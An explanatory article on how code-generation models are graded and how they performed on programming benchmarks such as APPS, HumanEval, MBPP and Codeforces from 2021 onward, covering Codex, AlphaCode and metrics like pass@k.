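# AI progress on competitive programming and code generation benchmarks, 2021 to 2026

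## How a program written by a model is graded

Program synthesis, or code generation, is the task of producing a working program from a description of what the program should do. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1960s. Since 2021 the leading systems have been large language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers have tested them largely on programming contest problems. These are suitable because each has a precise statement and a set of tests, so a computer can grade the solutions.

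Scores on these problems have risen greatly since 2021. That year, in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested several models on APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems. The best model fully solved about 1% of the test problems. In July 2026, an OpenAI system beat all the human finalists at the world finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. Interpreting either result requires knowing what counted as solving a problem and how many attempts the model had.

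### A contest problem and its tests

A short example is *Even Substrings*, from Codeforces, a website that holds weekly contests with tens of thousands of participants. The input is a string of up to 65,000 digits, each from 1 to 9. The program must print how many substrings (unbroken stretches of the string) are even when read as numbers. Identical substrings in different places count separately. In the problem statement's two example tests, the answer is 6 for 1234 (the substrings 2, 4, 12, 34, 234 and 1234) and 10 for 2244. The program may use up to 256 megabytes of memory and half a second per test.

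Contestants can run their programs on the example tests as often as they like, but the site judges submissions on hidden tests, which are usually much harder. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) includes some of the hidden tests for another Codeforces problem, about typing a string with a backspace key. The problem's example test has four cases, with strings of at most six letters. The hidden tests start with longer strings, followed by more than a hundred further tests of special cases. A submission has to pass all of them, and a contestant whose program fails may not learn why.

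The obvious program for *Even Substrings* converts every substring to a number and checks whether it is even. But a string of 65,000 digits has about 2.1 billion substrings, and even at a hundred million a second, far faster than Python could manage here, the program would need 21 seconds. A better program uses the fact that only the last digit decides whether a number is even. Exactly i substrings end at position i, and if the digit there is even, all of them are even. The program can therefore go through the string once and add up the positions of the even digits. For 1234 that gives 2 + 4 = 6. Both programs are correct, but only the second would finish within the time limit. Much of the difficulty of contest problems is in finding a fast enough method, since the size limits often rule out the first one that comes to mind.

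GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the slow program after training on APPS. Hendrycks and colleagues present it as a success because it passed all 18 APPS tests for the problem. On Codeforces, a single hidden test near the maximum length would have made it fail. A grade therefore depends on the program, the length of the test inputs and how strictly the grader enforces the time limit. For example, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's Codex model 1,000 attempts at each APPS problem of middling difficulty. It solved 3.7% of them within a three-second limit, and 7.9% when they also counted programs that ran out of time on some tests but failed none.

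### From searching for programs to predicting them

Before language models, program synthesis was mostly a search. In the deductive approach, which dates from around 1970, the user wrote a specification in formal logic, a theorem prover looked for a proof that some output satisfies it for every input, and the system extracted a program from the proof. Later systems searched among candidate programs directly. *Search-based Program Synthesis*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a function f(x, y) that returns the larger of two numbers. The specification is that f(x, y) must be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The system first tries a short candidate, say x. A checker finds an input for which this is wrong (x = 0, y = 1), the system searches again with that input as an added test, and after a few rounds it finds "if x ≤ y then y, else x". *Program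 Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) points out that a complete formal specification is often as hard to write as the program, and that the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. In the other main approach, the user gave only examples of inputs and outputs. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, can take a column of full names and one or two reformatted entries ("Smith, J." for John Smith) and fill in the rest. Examples are easy to give but ambiguous, since millions of FlashFill programs may fit a single example and most of them do something the user did not want.

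A language model trained on code treats the problem statement, written in ordinary English, as the beginning of a document. It continues the document one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, picking each token at random according to probabilities it has learned. Codex learned these probabilities from 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The user no longer needs formal logic, and the program can be in a general-purpose language such as Python. But unlike a deductive system's program, which is guaranteed by construction to meet its specification, a model's program is only a likely continuation of the text and may not even run. Because the tokens are picked at random, the model also writes a different program each time it is given the same problem, sometimes a right one and sometimes a wrong one. Graders therefore have to run the programs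 and estimate the model's probability of success.

### Strict accuracy and test-case average

Hendrycks and colleagues use two measures when the model submits one program per problem. Let P be the number of problems, T the number of hidden tests for a given problem, and t the number the model's program passes.

- **Test-case average** is the mean of t/T over the P problems.
- **Strict accuracy** is the share of the P problems for which t = T.

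Suppose a model's programs pass all 20 tests on one problem and 19 of 20 on another. The test-case average is 97.5% and the strict accuracy is 50%. A contest judge would also accept only the first program. The test-case average exists because strict accuracy in 2021 was so close to zero that it could hide real differences between models, but it is generous. On a problem whose only answers are YES and NO, a program that always prints YES may pass half of the tests. Chen and colleagues dropped the average for this kind of problem and kept strict accuracy.

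### pass@k

With several attempts per problem, the usual measure is pass@k: the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every hidden test. One could draw k programs and look, but the result would vary a good deal from one draw to the next. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n (they use 200), count the c programs that pass, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

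where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible handfuls of k programs that contain only failures. A benchmark's score is the average of this quantity over its problems.

A model's pass@k on a single problem depends heavily on k. Suppose the model writes n = 200 programs and c = 4 are correct. For k = 1, the chance of choosing an incorrect program is 196/200, so pass@1 is 0.02. For k = 10, the chance that all four correct programs fall outside the chosen ten is (190 × 189 × 188 × 187) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197), or about 0.81, so pass@10 is about 0.19. For k = 100, the numerator becomes 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 and the chance falls to about 0.06, so pass@100 is about 0.94.

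The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the true value of pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The count c then follows a binomial distribution, and the identity C(n, c) × C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = C(n − k, c) turns the expected value of the fraction into

Σ C(n − k, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c) = (1 − p)^k

with the sum running over c from 0 to n − k. There is a tempting shortcut, which is to put the observed rate c/n in place of p. In the example it gives 1 − 0.98^100, or 0.87, where the estimator gives 0.94. The shortcut amounts to drawing with replacement: a hundred such draws from 200 programs reach only about 79 different ones. On average it comes out too low, and the shortfall shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory could improve its score just by drawing more samples.

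A pass@k score is an average over problems, so it doesn't show how success is spread among them. A model that always solves one problem in fifty and always fails the rest scores 2% at both k = 1 and k = 100. A model with a 2% chance on every problem also scores 2% at k = 1, but it scores 87% at k = 100. The score also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, because more varied attempts help when only one has to succeed.

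A high pass@100 is of little use to someone who cannot tell which program is right. In the worked example, a hundred samples contain two correct programs on average, but picking one at random still succeeds only 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that has seen the tests and picks the best sample. They also tried choosing the program to which the model assigned the highest average token probability, which an ordinary user could do. On their own set of 164 short Python tasks, a version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% with a single sample, 44.5% when they used this method to choose among a hundred, and 77.5% with the oracle. Most of the gain from sampling therefore depended on having the tests. Pass@k is a realistic figure for users who already have good tests.

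### n@k

Contestants can try things out in private but are penalized for each wrong submission, so contests fall somewhere between allowing one attempt and allowing unlimited attempts. Li and colleagues therefore use n@k, the percentage of problems solved when the model generates k programs and submits only n of them. (This n is not the sample size in the formula above.) The system may choose its submissions by any method that uses only what a contestant could see, such as the example tests. Their standard setting is ten submissions, or 10@k. When n equals k, the system submits every program and the measure is the same as pass@k, so pass@k is the upper limit for any method of choosing.

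In the worked example, filtering the programs before submitting them can greatly raise the chance of success without any change to the model. Ten submissions picked at random from the 200 programs include a correct one 19% of the time. If 20 of the 200 pass the example tests, including all four correct ones, ten picked at random from those 20 include a correct one about 96% of the time.

### Why graders stopped comparing text

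Earlier work often graded a program by its resemblance to a reference solution. The common score was BLEU, a machine translation measure of how many short runs of words two texts share. BLEU is a poor guide to whether a program is correct. Changing one character in the slow program for *Even Substrings* can make it count odd numbers, which gives wrong answers, but the program would still score high against the original because the text is almost identical. The fast program gives the same answers as the slow one but would score low against it because they share little text.

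Hendrycks and colleagues tested BLEU on APPS by scoring each generated program against the human solution it matched best. Their results include GPT-Neo, an openly available model about 27 times the size of the small GPT-2.

| Model and measure | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, BLEU | 27.1 | 29.1 | 29.3 |
| GPT-Neo, test-case average | 14.7% | 9.9% | 6.5% |
| Small GPT-2, BLEU | 26.8 | 29.7 | 30.2 |
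| Small GPT-2, test-case average | 5.6% | 6.9% | 4.4% |

GPT-Neo's BLEU score rose as the problems got harder, while the share of tests it passed fell by more than half and its strict accuracy fell from 3.9% to zero. BLEU also ranked the small GPT-2 above GPT-Neo on the two harder levels, although GPT-Neo passed more tests there. Chen and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of Codex's correct and incorrect programs for a given task overlapped heavily, so no cut-off could have separated them. After 2021 the main benchmarks graded programs by running them.

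### The contests and their ratings

Results against human programmers come from a handful of contests. Codeforces gives every contestant a rating. Mike Mirzayanov (2015) describes the method in *Open Codeforces Rating System* as the Elo system from chess extended to many players at once. A contestant rated 200 points above another should finish ahead about 75% of the time, and one 400 points above about 90% of the time. After each contest, a contestant's rating rises if they placed better than expected and falls if they placed worse. Problems also have ratings, from 800 for the easiest to 3500 for the hardest.

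The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the annual world contest for secondary-school students. Under the 2025 rules, on each of two days contestants have five hours to solve three tasks. Each task is worth up to 100 points and allows at most 50 submissions. Tasks are divided into subtasks that earn points separately, so a program that is too slow for the largest inputs can still score. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the equivalent for university teams and draws almost 60,000 students a year, according to Li and colleagues. It gives no partial credit, and wrong submissions add penalty time.

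AtCoder runs algorithm contests and heuristic contests. The algorithm contests resemble those on Codeforces, where an answer is either right or wrong. AtCoder says a heuristic contest sets a single problem whose best possible solution is hard to find, and ranks contestants by the quality of their solutions. The ranking during the contest is provisional, and the final ranking uses a larger set of new inputs. Strict accuracy and pass@k don't apply here, because each solution gets a score that is compared with other contestants' scores instead of passing or failing a list of tests.

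## 2021: APPS and Codex set the starting point

Three benchmarks appeared in 2021: APPS in May, OpenAI's HumanEval in July and Google's MBPP in August. Language models could already solve a fair share of the short exercises in HumanEval and MBPP, but only about one in a hundred of the contest problems in APPS. The 2021 papers contain a good deal of evidence about the reasons for this gap.

### What APPS contains

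Hendrycks and colleagues collected the 10,000 problems from public sites where programmers practise and compete, including Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces. They wrote a separate parser for each site, converted pictures of equations into text, and dropped duplicates and problems that rely on a figure. Students spent about six months cleaning up the dataset, which includes more than 130,000 tests and about 232,000 human-written solutions. The average problem statement is 293 words long. Half of the problems are for training and half for testing, and the test problems have an average of 21 tests each.

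Each site has its own difficulty scale, so Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the problems into three levels. A Kattis problem, for example, counts as introductory if its difficulty rating is below 3 and as competition level if it is above 5.

| Level | Typical problem | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Count the vowels in a string | 2,639 | 1,000 |
| Interview | A question about trees or graphs, as in a hard job interview | 2,000 | 3,000 |
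| Competition | A task from the IOI or a university contest | 361 | 1,000 |

Interview problems make up three-fifths of the APPS test half, so they weigh most heavily in any overall average. The training half has only 361 competition-level problems.

### The first scores

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four models: two versions of GPT-2, with 0.1 and 1.5 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts); GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion; and GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model. GPT-2 had been trained on ordinary text, so the team first trained it further on 30 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. GPT-Neo had already been trained on GitHub code. The team then fine-tuned these three models on the training half of APPS, teaching them to predict a human solution from a problem statement. They could not fine-tune GPT-3 because its weights were not public, so they put two solved problems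 into the prompt before each new one.

These were the strict accuracies, with one program per problem:

| Model | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, two examples | 0.20% | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.06% | 3 |
| GPT-2 0.1B, fine-tuned | 1.00% | 0.33% | 0.00% | 0.40% | 20 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, fine-tuned | 1.30% | 0.70% | 0.00% | 0.68% | 34 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, fine-tuned | 3.90% | 0.57% | 0.00% | 1.12% | 56 |

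Two of the three problems that GPT-3 solved were simple, such as turning a formula in the problem statement into code. For the third, Hendrycks and colleagues could not rule out a lucky guess or a memorized solution. About 59% of GPT-3's programs for introductory problems contained syntax errors, such as a missing colon or an unclosed bracket, which stop a program from running. For GPT-Neo the figure was about 3%. Hendrycks and colleagues described the fall in syntax errors as exponential and thought that separate tools for repairing syntax might become unnecessary. But only 3.9% of GPT-Neo's introductory programs were correct.

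One GPT-2 program, for example, looks like the work of someone who knows the subject, but it passed none of the tests. The problem gives two whole numbers, n and m, and asks for the number of pairs of lists (a, b) in which each list has m whole-number entries from 1 to n, a never decreases, b never increases, and no entry of a is larger than the entry of b in the same position. Writing a followed by b backwards gives a single list of 2m entries that never decreases, and any such list splits back into a valid pair, so the answer is C(n + 2m − 1, 2m). GPT-2 wrote a tidy routine for computing binomial coefficients modulo a large prime, which is common in contest code, but then printed C(n, m) × C(m − 1, n − 1). For n = m = 2, the program prints 1 instead of 5, and whenever n is larger than m, it prints 0.

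Among the fine-tuned models, larger ones scored higher. A fifteenfold increase in size raised the score from 0.40% to 0.68%, and going from there to GPT-Neo, which was less than twice as large, raised it to 1.12%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that GPT-Neo might have done better because it had trained on more code, because it was larger, or because its designers had chosen better settings. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. The scores are also very low, and a few of GPT-Neo's 56 successes were wrong programs that passed because the problem had only two or three tests. Extra attempts also helped. With five attempts per problem, the smallest GPT-2 solved 1.02%, more than the 1.5-billion-parameter version solved with one.

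Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that solving APPS "without unreasonable amounts of computational resources may require architectural or algorithmic improvements". This cautious claim left open the possibility that enough computation might solve it without such improvements.

### Codex and HumanEval

To make Codex, Chen and colleagues trained GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on a further 100 billion tokens of Python from 54 million public repositories (project folders) on GitHub. They removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits. They also added tokens for runs of spaces, which Python uses to mark program structure, and this cut the number of tokens needed to represent code by about 30%. Otherwise the training was ordinary next-token prediction. A related version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests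 code while a programmer types. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) date Copilot's first preview to June 2021 in *Vibe Coding*, a review of AI-assisted programming.

To test Codex, Chen and colleagues wrote 164 problems by hand and named the set HumanEval. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, often with examples. The model writes the rest of the function, which is checked for correctness with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. The team wrote new problems because Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories contained solutions to Codeforces problems.

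The problems vary a lot in difficulty. When the task was to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, 90% of the largest model's samples were correct. When it was to sum the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, 17% were correct. In a third problem, the model was given a routine that scrambles a text by rotating its letters in groups of three, and had to write the function that undoes it. About 0.5% of those samples were correct.

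| Model | Parameters | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 12 million | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| Codex | 85 million | 8.2% | 22.4% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |

The largest Codex model had a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, and its pass@1 was about 27 percentage points higher, an average of 2.7 points per doubling in size. Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of unseen code, fell more regularly with size. It was proportional to N^(−0.13), where N is the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase in size lowered it by about 26%.

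The training data mattered at least as much as size. A 12-billion-parameter GPT model without the extra training on code solved none of the problems, while Codex at the same size solved 28.8%. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, another openly available model, were trained on text that was 8% GitHub code, and their scores fell in between. GPT-J did slightly worse than a Codex model one-twentieth its size. Chen and colleagues were surprised that starting from a trained GPT model gave no better final result than starting from scratch, although training was faster. They thought the code dataset was perhaps so large that the earlier training on ordinary text no longer made a difference.

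Chen and colleagues improved Codex further by fine-tuning it on practice problems, since much of what is on GitHub, such as configuration files and stored data, has little to do with writing a function from a description. They collected around 10,000 problems from contest and interview-preparation sites and made about 40,000 more by running the tests of open-source projects and recording each function's inputs and outputs. They then had Codex attempt every problem 100 times and discarded the ones it never solved as too hard or too vague. Fine-tuning on the rest produced Codex-S, which beat plain Codex by an average across model sizes of 6.5 points at pass@1 and 15.1 points at pass@100.

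Repeated sampling could make up for a much smaller model. With 100 samples per problem, the 300-million-parameter Codex solved 36.3% of the problems, more than a model forty times larger solved with one sample. For users without tests, Chen and colleagues tried two alternatives to choosing the sample with the highest average token probability. Choosing by total probability could be slightly worse than picking at random, probably because a total favours short programs. They also trained a model to describe code and chose the program for which it gave the original description the highest probability. This was better than picking at random but worse than using average probability.

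### MBPP

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) found a similar effect of size with Google's models, which had between 244 million and 137 billion parameters. Their training data included web pages that contained code, such as tutorials and question-and-answer sites, but no collection of source files. The paper's benchmark, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), has 974 short tasks written by people with basic knowledge of Python. Each task comes with three tests, which are included in the prompt.

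The share of tasks solved by at least one of 80 samples rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of model size, reaching 59.6% for the largest model with no sign of levelling off. Single samples from that model were right only about 16% of the time. Fine-tuning on just 374 tasks added about 10 points at most sizes. Such a large gain from so few examples suggests that pretraining had already supplied much of the necessary knowledge, and that fine-tuning mainly taught the models what kind of answer to give.

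The largest model did well on single operations, such as removing the spaces from a string, and on common interview questions. It did badly on tasks that combined several requirements, often solving only one part. It also tended to answer a more familiar question than the one it was given. For example, when asked for the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, it returned the largest digit.

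Austin and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict a program's output. Given a correct program and an input, it was right 16% of the time. Given two examples of inputs and outputs instead of the program, it was right 27% of the time. No combination of code, description and examples took it above 29%. A programmer checks a draft by tracing through it, which a model with these results could hardly have done. It could use human corrections, though. On 50 tasks, up to four one-sentence hints raised the share solved from 30% to 65%.

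HumanEval and MBPP no longer separate the best models well, and Michels and colleagues describe the early benchmarks as saturated. In *The Capability Frontier* (2026), the best single model scores 97.4% on the Python part of HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages, and 86.2% on MBPP. Some of the remaining failures on MBPP probably come from flawed tasks. One task is to find "the number of squares in a rectangle", with no explanation of what that means. When Austin and colleagues tested their largest model on 100 tasks before and after correcting such flaws, its score rose from 63% to 79%.

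### What Codex got wrong

To test the limits of Codex, Chen and colleagues wrote 13 simple instructions for changing a string, such as "convert the string to lowercase" and "remove every third character", and chained them into longer artificial problems. Each added step cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three. At that rate, Codex would solve a six-step problem 32 to 243 times less often than a one-step problem. Chen and colleagues point out that a human programmer who can handle two steps can handle six.

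Codex also made mistakes in matching operations to variables. One prompt asked for a function that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of the four numbers. Codex added 3 to y and subtracted 4 from x, but it left w unchanged and returned only the product of z and w. In other cases it called functions that did not exist. It was trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code, far more than any programmer reads in a career. Even so, Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had completed one introductory course to solve more HumanEval problems than Codex.

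Chen and colleagues placed finished functions in the prompt ahead of a new problem. Codex wrote worse code when those functions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. This fits how Codex was trained, which was to continue a file in the style of what came before. Larger models are better at that, whether the style is good or bad.

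### Codex on APPS

Chen and colleagues also ran the 12-billion-parameter Codex on APPS. They did not fine-tune it on the training half, but added one example of an input and output to each prompt to show the format. With one attempt it solved 4.14% of introductory problems, 0.14% of interview problems and 0.02% of competition problems. Over all levels this comes to 0.92%, according to the averages in *CodeRL* (2022), a paper on a later training method. GPT-Neo, at less than a quarter of the size, had reached 1.12% after fine-tuning. The comparison is a little unfair to Codex, because Chen and colleagues used a sampling temperature that suited large numbers of attempts. *CodeRL* also has results for a GPT-J model fine-tuned on APPS:

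| Model and measure | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 12B, pass@1 | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% | 0.92% |
| Codex 12B, 1,000 samples, one chosen with the example tests | 22.78% | 2.64% | 3.04% | 6.75% |
| Codex 12B, pass@1000 | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% | 7.87% |
| GPT-J 6B, fine-tuned, pass@1 | 5.60% | 1.00% | 0.50% | 1.82% |
| GPT-J 6B, fine-tuned, pass@1000 | 35.20% | 13.15% | 13.51% | 17.63% |

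The example tests in the problem statements worked well for selecting a correct program. Choosing one of the samples that passed them solved 6.75% of problems, not far below the 7.87% for which at least one of 1,000 samples was correct. For the remaining problems, more than nine in ten, every sample was wrong, so better selection could not have helped.

Codex solved 72% of HumanEval with 100 samples but little of APPS with 1,000, partly because of the format. Most APPS problems require a complete program that reads input and prints output, and Codex had mostly seen other kinds of code. Fine-tuning on APPS removes this handicap, and GPT-J gained a lot from it. GPT-J is half the size of Codex, but after fine-tuning it solved more than twice as many problems with 1,000 samples, although thin tests let more wrong programs through when there are that many attempts. With a single attempt it still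 solved under 2%, so the format can't be the main reason for Codex's low score on APPS.

Slow code explains only a small share of the failures. Codex solved 3.23% of competition problems with 1,000 samples, and would have solved 5.85% if programs that ran out of time but failed no test had counted.

The larger difference is that a HumanEval description usually says what to compute, so the model only has to write it in Python, while a contest problem describes a situation and leaves the solver to find the method. The statement of *Even Substrings*, for example, doesn't mention that only the last digit matters. Austin and colleagues suspected that this difference was why models did so badly on contest problems, so they wrote the MBPP tasks to be more literal. They did not test the idea, but it fits the scores, which fall steeply from the introductory level to the levels where the main difficulty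 is finding an algorithm.

The introductory APPS problems need no complicated algorithm, yet Codex solved only a quarter of them even with 1,000 samples. The length of the problem statements was probably a large part of the reason. A statement of several hundred words contains many details that a program must get right at once, and even with one-sentence instructions, Codex's pass rate fell by half or more with each added step.

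## Early 2022: AlphaCode and sampling on a large scale

With 1,000 samples per problem, Codex still failed on more than nine in ten APPS problems. In February 2022 DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, announced AlphaCode, which had far more training on contest problems than Codex. It drew up to a million samples per problem and chose at most ten to submit. The announcement, *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022), put the system at about the level of the median competitor on Codeforces.

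### Training and the CodeContests dataset

AlphaCode's language model has an encoder that processes the whole problem statement and a decoder that generates the program. Li and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 300 million to 41 billion parameters, on 715 gigabytes of GitHub code in twelve programming languages. With ten submissions chosen from 100,000 samples, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 10.5% of their validation problems without pretraining, 15.5% after pretraining on Python alone, and 21.5% after pretraining on all twelve languages.

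They then fine-tuned the models on CodeContests, a dataset they built from Codeforces and older public collections. It has 13,328 training problems, 117 validation problems for choosing settings, and 165 test problems. A training problem has about 920 human submissions on average, a little over a third of them correct. All the training material was public by 14 July 2021, and every validation and test problem appeared after that date.

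Codeforces doesn't display its longest tests, so Li and colleagues made extra tests by altering existing inputs. They kept a new input only if 30 correct human programs gave the same output for it. The added tests brought the validation problems to about 200 tests each and exposed most wrong programs, although many slow programs still passed.

To make use of the incorrect submissions, the team labelled each training program as correct or incorrect, and always asked for a correct one at test time. They also changed the training objective. Ordinary next-token training pushes a model to give some probability to every solution in the data, but a contestant needs only one that works. With a method called GOLD, the training gradient becomes

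−Σ w(s) ∇ log P(s), where w(s) = max(√P(s), 0.05)

and P(s) is the probability that the model currently gives to token s. A token with probability 0.81 gets a weight of 0.9, and one with probability 0.01 gets 0.1. The model therefore learns mostly from solutions it already finds plausible. These and two or three smaller changes raised the 1-billion-parameter model's 10@100k score from 15.2% to 21.5%.

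### From a million programs to ten

A million near-copies of one program would be useless, so AlphaCode varies its samples on purpose. It writes half of them in Python and half in C++, and it puts a random difficulty rating and random topic tags, such as "number theory", at the top of each prompt. (Codeforces publishes the real tags only after a contest.)

The tags affect which programs AlphaCode writes. One problem is to find, for a given prime P of at least 5, two different numbers from 2 to P that leave the same remainder when they divide P. The pair 2 and P − 1 always works, since both leave 1. AlphaCode found 29 correct programs in 2,048 samples with the tag "number theory" and 9 with the tag "brute force". Over the whole validation set, though, the true tags worked no better than new random tags for each sample (13.3% against 13.5% for the 1-billion-parameter model). The benefit of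 tags seems to come more from variety than from good hints.

AlphaCode then runs every program on the example tests and discards those that fail. Thousands can remain, and many of them do the same thing with different code. To group them, the system uses a second model, which Li and colleagues trained to write new test inputs from a problem statement. Nobody knows the right outputs for these inputs, and some of them break the problem's rules, but they still show which programs behave alike. AlphaCode runs up to 8,192 of the remaining programs on 50 such inputs and clusters those with identical outputs. It then submits one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, up to a total of ten. This works because correct programs agree with one another, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways.

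For the largest model on the validation problems, the numbers were:

| Stage | Programs per problem | Share of samples | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Passing the example tests | about 7,300 on average | 0.73% | 92.3% have at least one |
| Submission after clustering | 10 | 0.001% | 34.2% solved |

The average of 7,300 combines very different results, since only about a third of the problems had a pass rate clearly above zero. On 58% of the problems, at least one program passed the examples but none of the ten submissions was correct. Better selection would have solved some of these problems, because the solve rate was much higher when Li and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions.

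### What a few more points cost

These are the shares of validation problems solved with ten submissions:

| Samples per problem | 1B | 9B | 41B | 41B with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.4% | 16.9% | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 17.3% | 22.6% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 21.5% | 27.1% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 24.2% | 30.1% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

The solve rate grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each tenfold increase adds a similar number of points, though the gains shrink somewhat at the largest sample counts. For the 41-billion-parameter model without clustering, the last tenfold increase, to one million samples per problem, added 3.6 points. If that rate continued, each additional point would take about 1.9 times as many samples. Three more points would take almost seven million samples per problem, and reaching 50% would take about 100 billion.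 With clustering, the last increase added only 2.4 points, and at that rate three more points would take about 18 million samples. Even the 1-billion-parameter model, at 4.74 samples a second on one of Google's AI chips, needed about 59 chip-hours to generate a million samples.

The formula for pass@k suggests one way this pattern can arise. If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.001 per sample, pass@k is about 10% at k = 100, 63% at k = 1,000 and nearly 100% at k = 10,000, so the model typically needs around 1/p samples to solve it. If as many problems have a p between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.0001 and 0.001, and so on down, each tenfold increase in k adds the same number of solved problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) reports that for several other models and tasks, the share of problems with at least one correct sample also kept rising, often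 log-linearly, as the number of samples grew over four orders of magnitude.

A larger model needs fewer samples to solve the same number of problems. The 41-billion-parameter model solved about as many with 10,000 samples as the 1-billion-parameter model did with a million, although Li and colleagues had stopped the larger model's training early for lack of resources. Each sample from a larger model takes more computation, but when enough computation was available for sampling, the larger models still solved more problems than smaller ones given the same amount.

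The largest model solved 29.6% of the test problems with 100,000 samples and clustering. Without clustering, it solved 69.5% of the problems with difficulty ratings of 800 to 1100, 20.6% of those rated 1600 to 1900, and under 8% of those rated 2400 or more.

### The Codeforces test

Li and colleagues also entered AlphaCode in all ten Codeforces contests of December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. Codeforces judged the programs on its full hidden tests, which avoided the weaknesses of the team's own tests. On average, 54.3% of contestants did better than AlphaCode, and its rank ranged from the top 21% to the top 74%. Its estimated rating was 1238, higher than that of 72% of users who had competed in the previous six months. Li and colleagues suspect that the 72% figure looks better than the contest ranks because stronger contestants compete more often.

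AlphaCode reached its middling rank by solving only a few problems per contest. In the first of three runs, it solved 15 problems across the ten contests, between one and three in each, and most were rated 1300 or less. The hardest problem it solved within ten submissions was rated 1700. In a run without the ten-submission limit, it also solved one rated 1800, after 91 wrong submissions. In DeepMind's announcement, Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, compared AlphaCode to "a promising new competitor".

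The test differed from a person's participation in several ways:

- **Time.** The contests had already ended. The team simulated 7,500 AI chips working throughout each one, and submitted one program after 12 minutes, five after an hour and the rest after 108 minutes, or earlier if enough samples had passed the examples. The average rank would have been 48.4% with the smallest possible time penalties and 77.2% with the largest.
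- **Extra information.** Some problems accept several different answers. For these, the team replaced the output in the example test with the one most human solutions gave, which no contestant could have known. This affected about five of the problems that AlphaCode solved.
- **No debugging.** A person whose program fails looks for the mistake and corrects it. AlphaCode drew its samples independently and went on to the next candidate.
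- **No hacking.** In some contests people earn points by finding inputs that break other contestants' programs. AlphaCode did not take part in this.

The three runs gave average ranks of 60.3%, 50.8% and 51.9%. The second and third runs reused the first run's samples in a different order, so the spread understates how much the result might vary with new samples or a newly trained model.

### Copying or solving

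One of the problems AlphaCode solved has n singers in n towns around a circle. Singer i starts at home with a concert of a_i minutes and tours the towns in order, adding a_i minutes at each stop. The input is the total concert time b_i in each town, and the program must recover the a_i. Each singer performs for a_i(1 + 2 + ... + n) minutes altogether, so dividing the sum of all the b_i by n(n + 1)/2 gives S, the sum of the a_i. From one town to the next, every singer's concert gets longer by their own a, except that singer i drops from n × a_i to a_i on starting the tour. Therefore b_i − b_(i−1) = S − n × a_i, which gives

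a_i = (S − b_i + b_(i−1)) / n

For the totals 12, 16 and 14, S is 7 and the answer is 3, 1, 3. AlphaCode's program applies this formula in one pass through the list. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked through this example in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English* and called the system "absolutely astounding".

AlphaCode's programs would be less impressive if the model had seen them before. To check for this, Li and colleagues submitted one solution from every training problem to every validation problem. These submissions solved none of the validation problems, but they solved 4.1% when the problems were split at random instead of by date. The researchers also looked for the longest stretch of text that each of 100 AlphaCode programs shared with the training data. These stretches were about as long as those in human programs and mostly contained routine code for reading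 input. They then read 50 programs more closely and found no copied core logic. Such checks would miss a familiar method written in new code, but human contestants also reuse methods.

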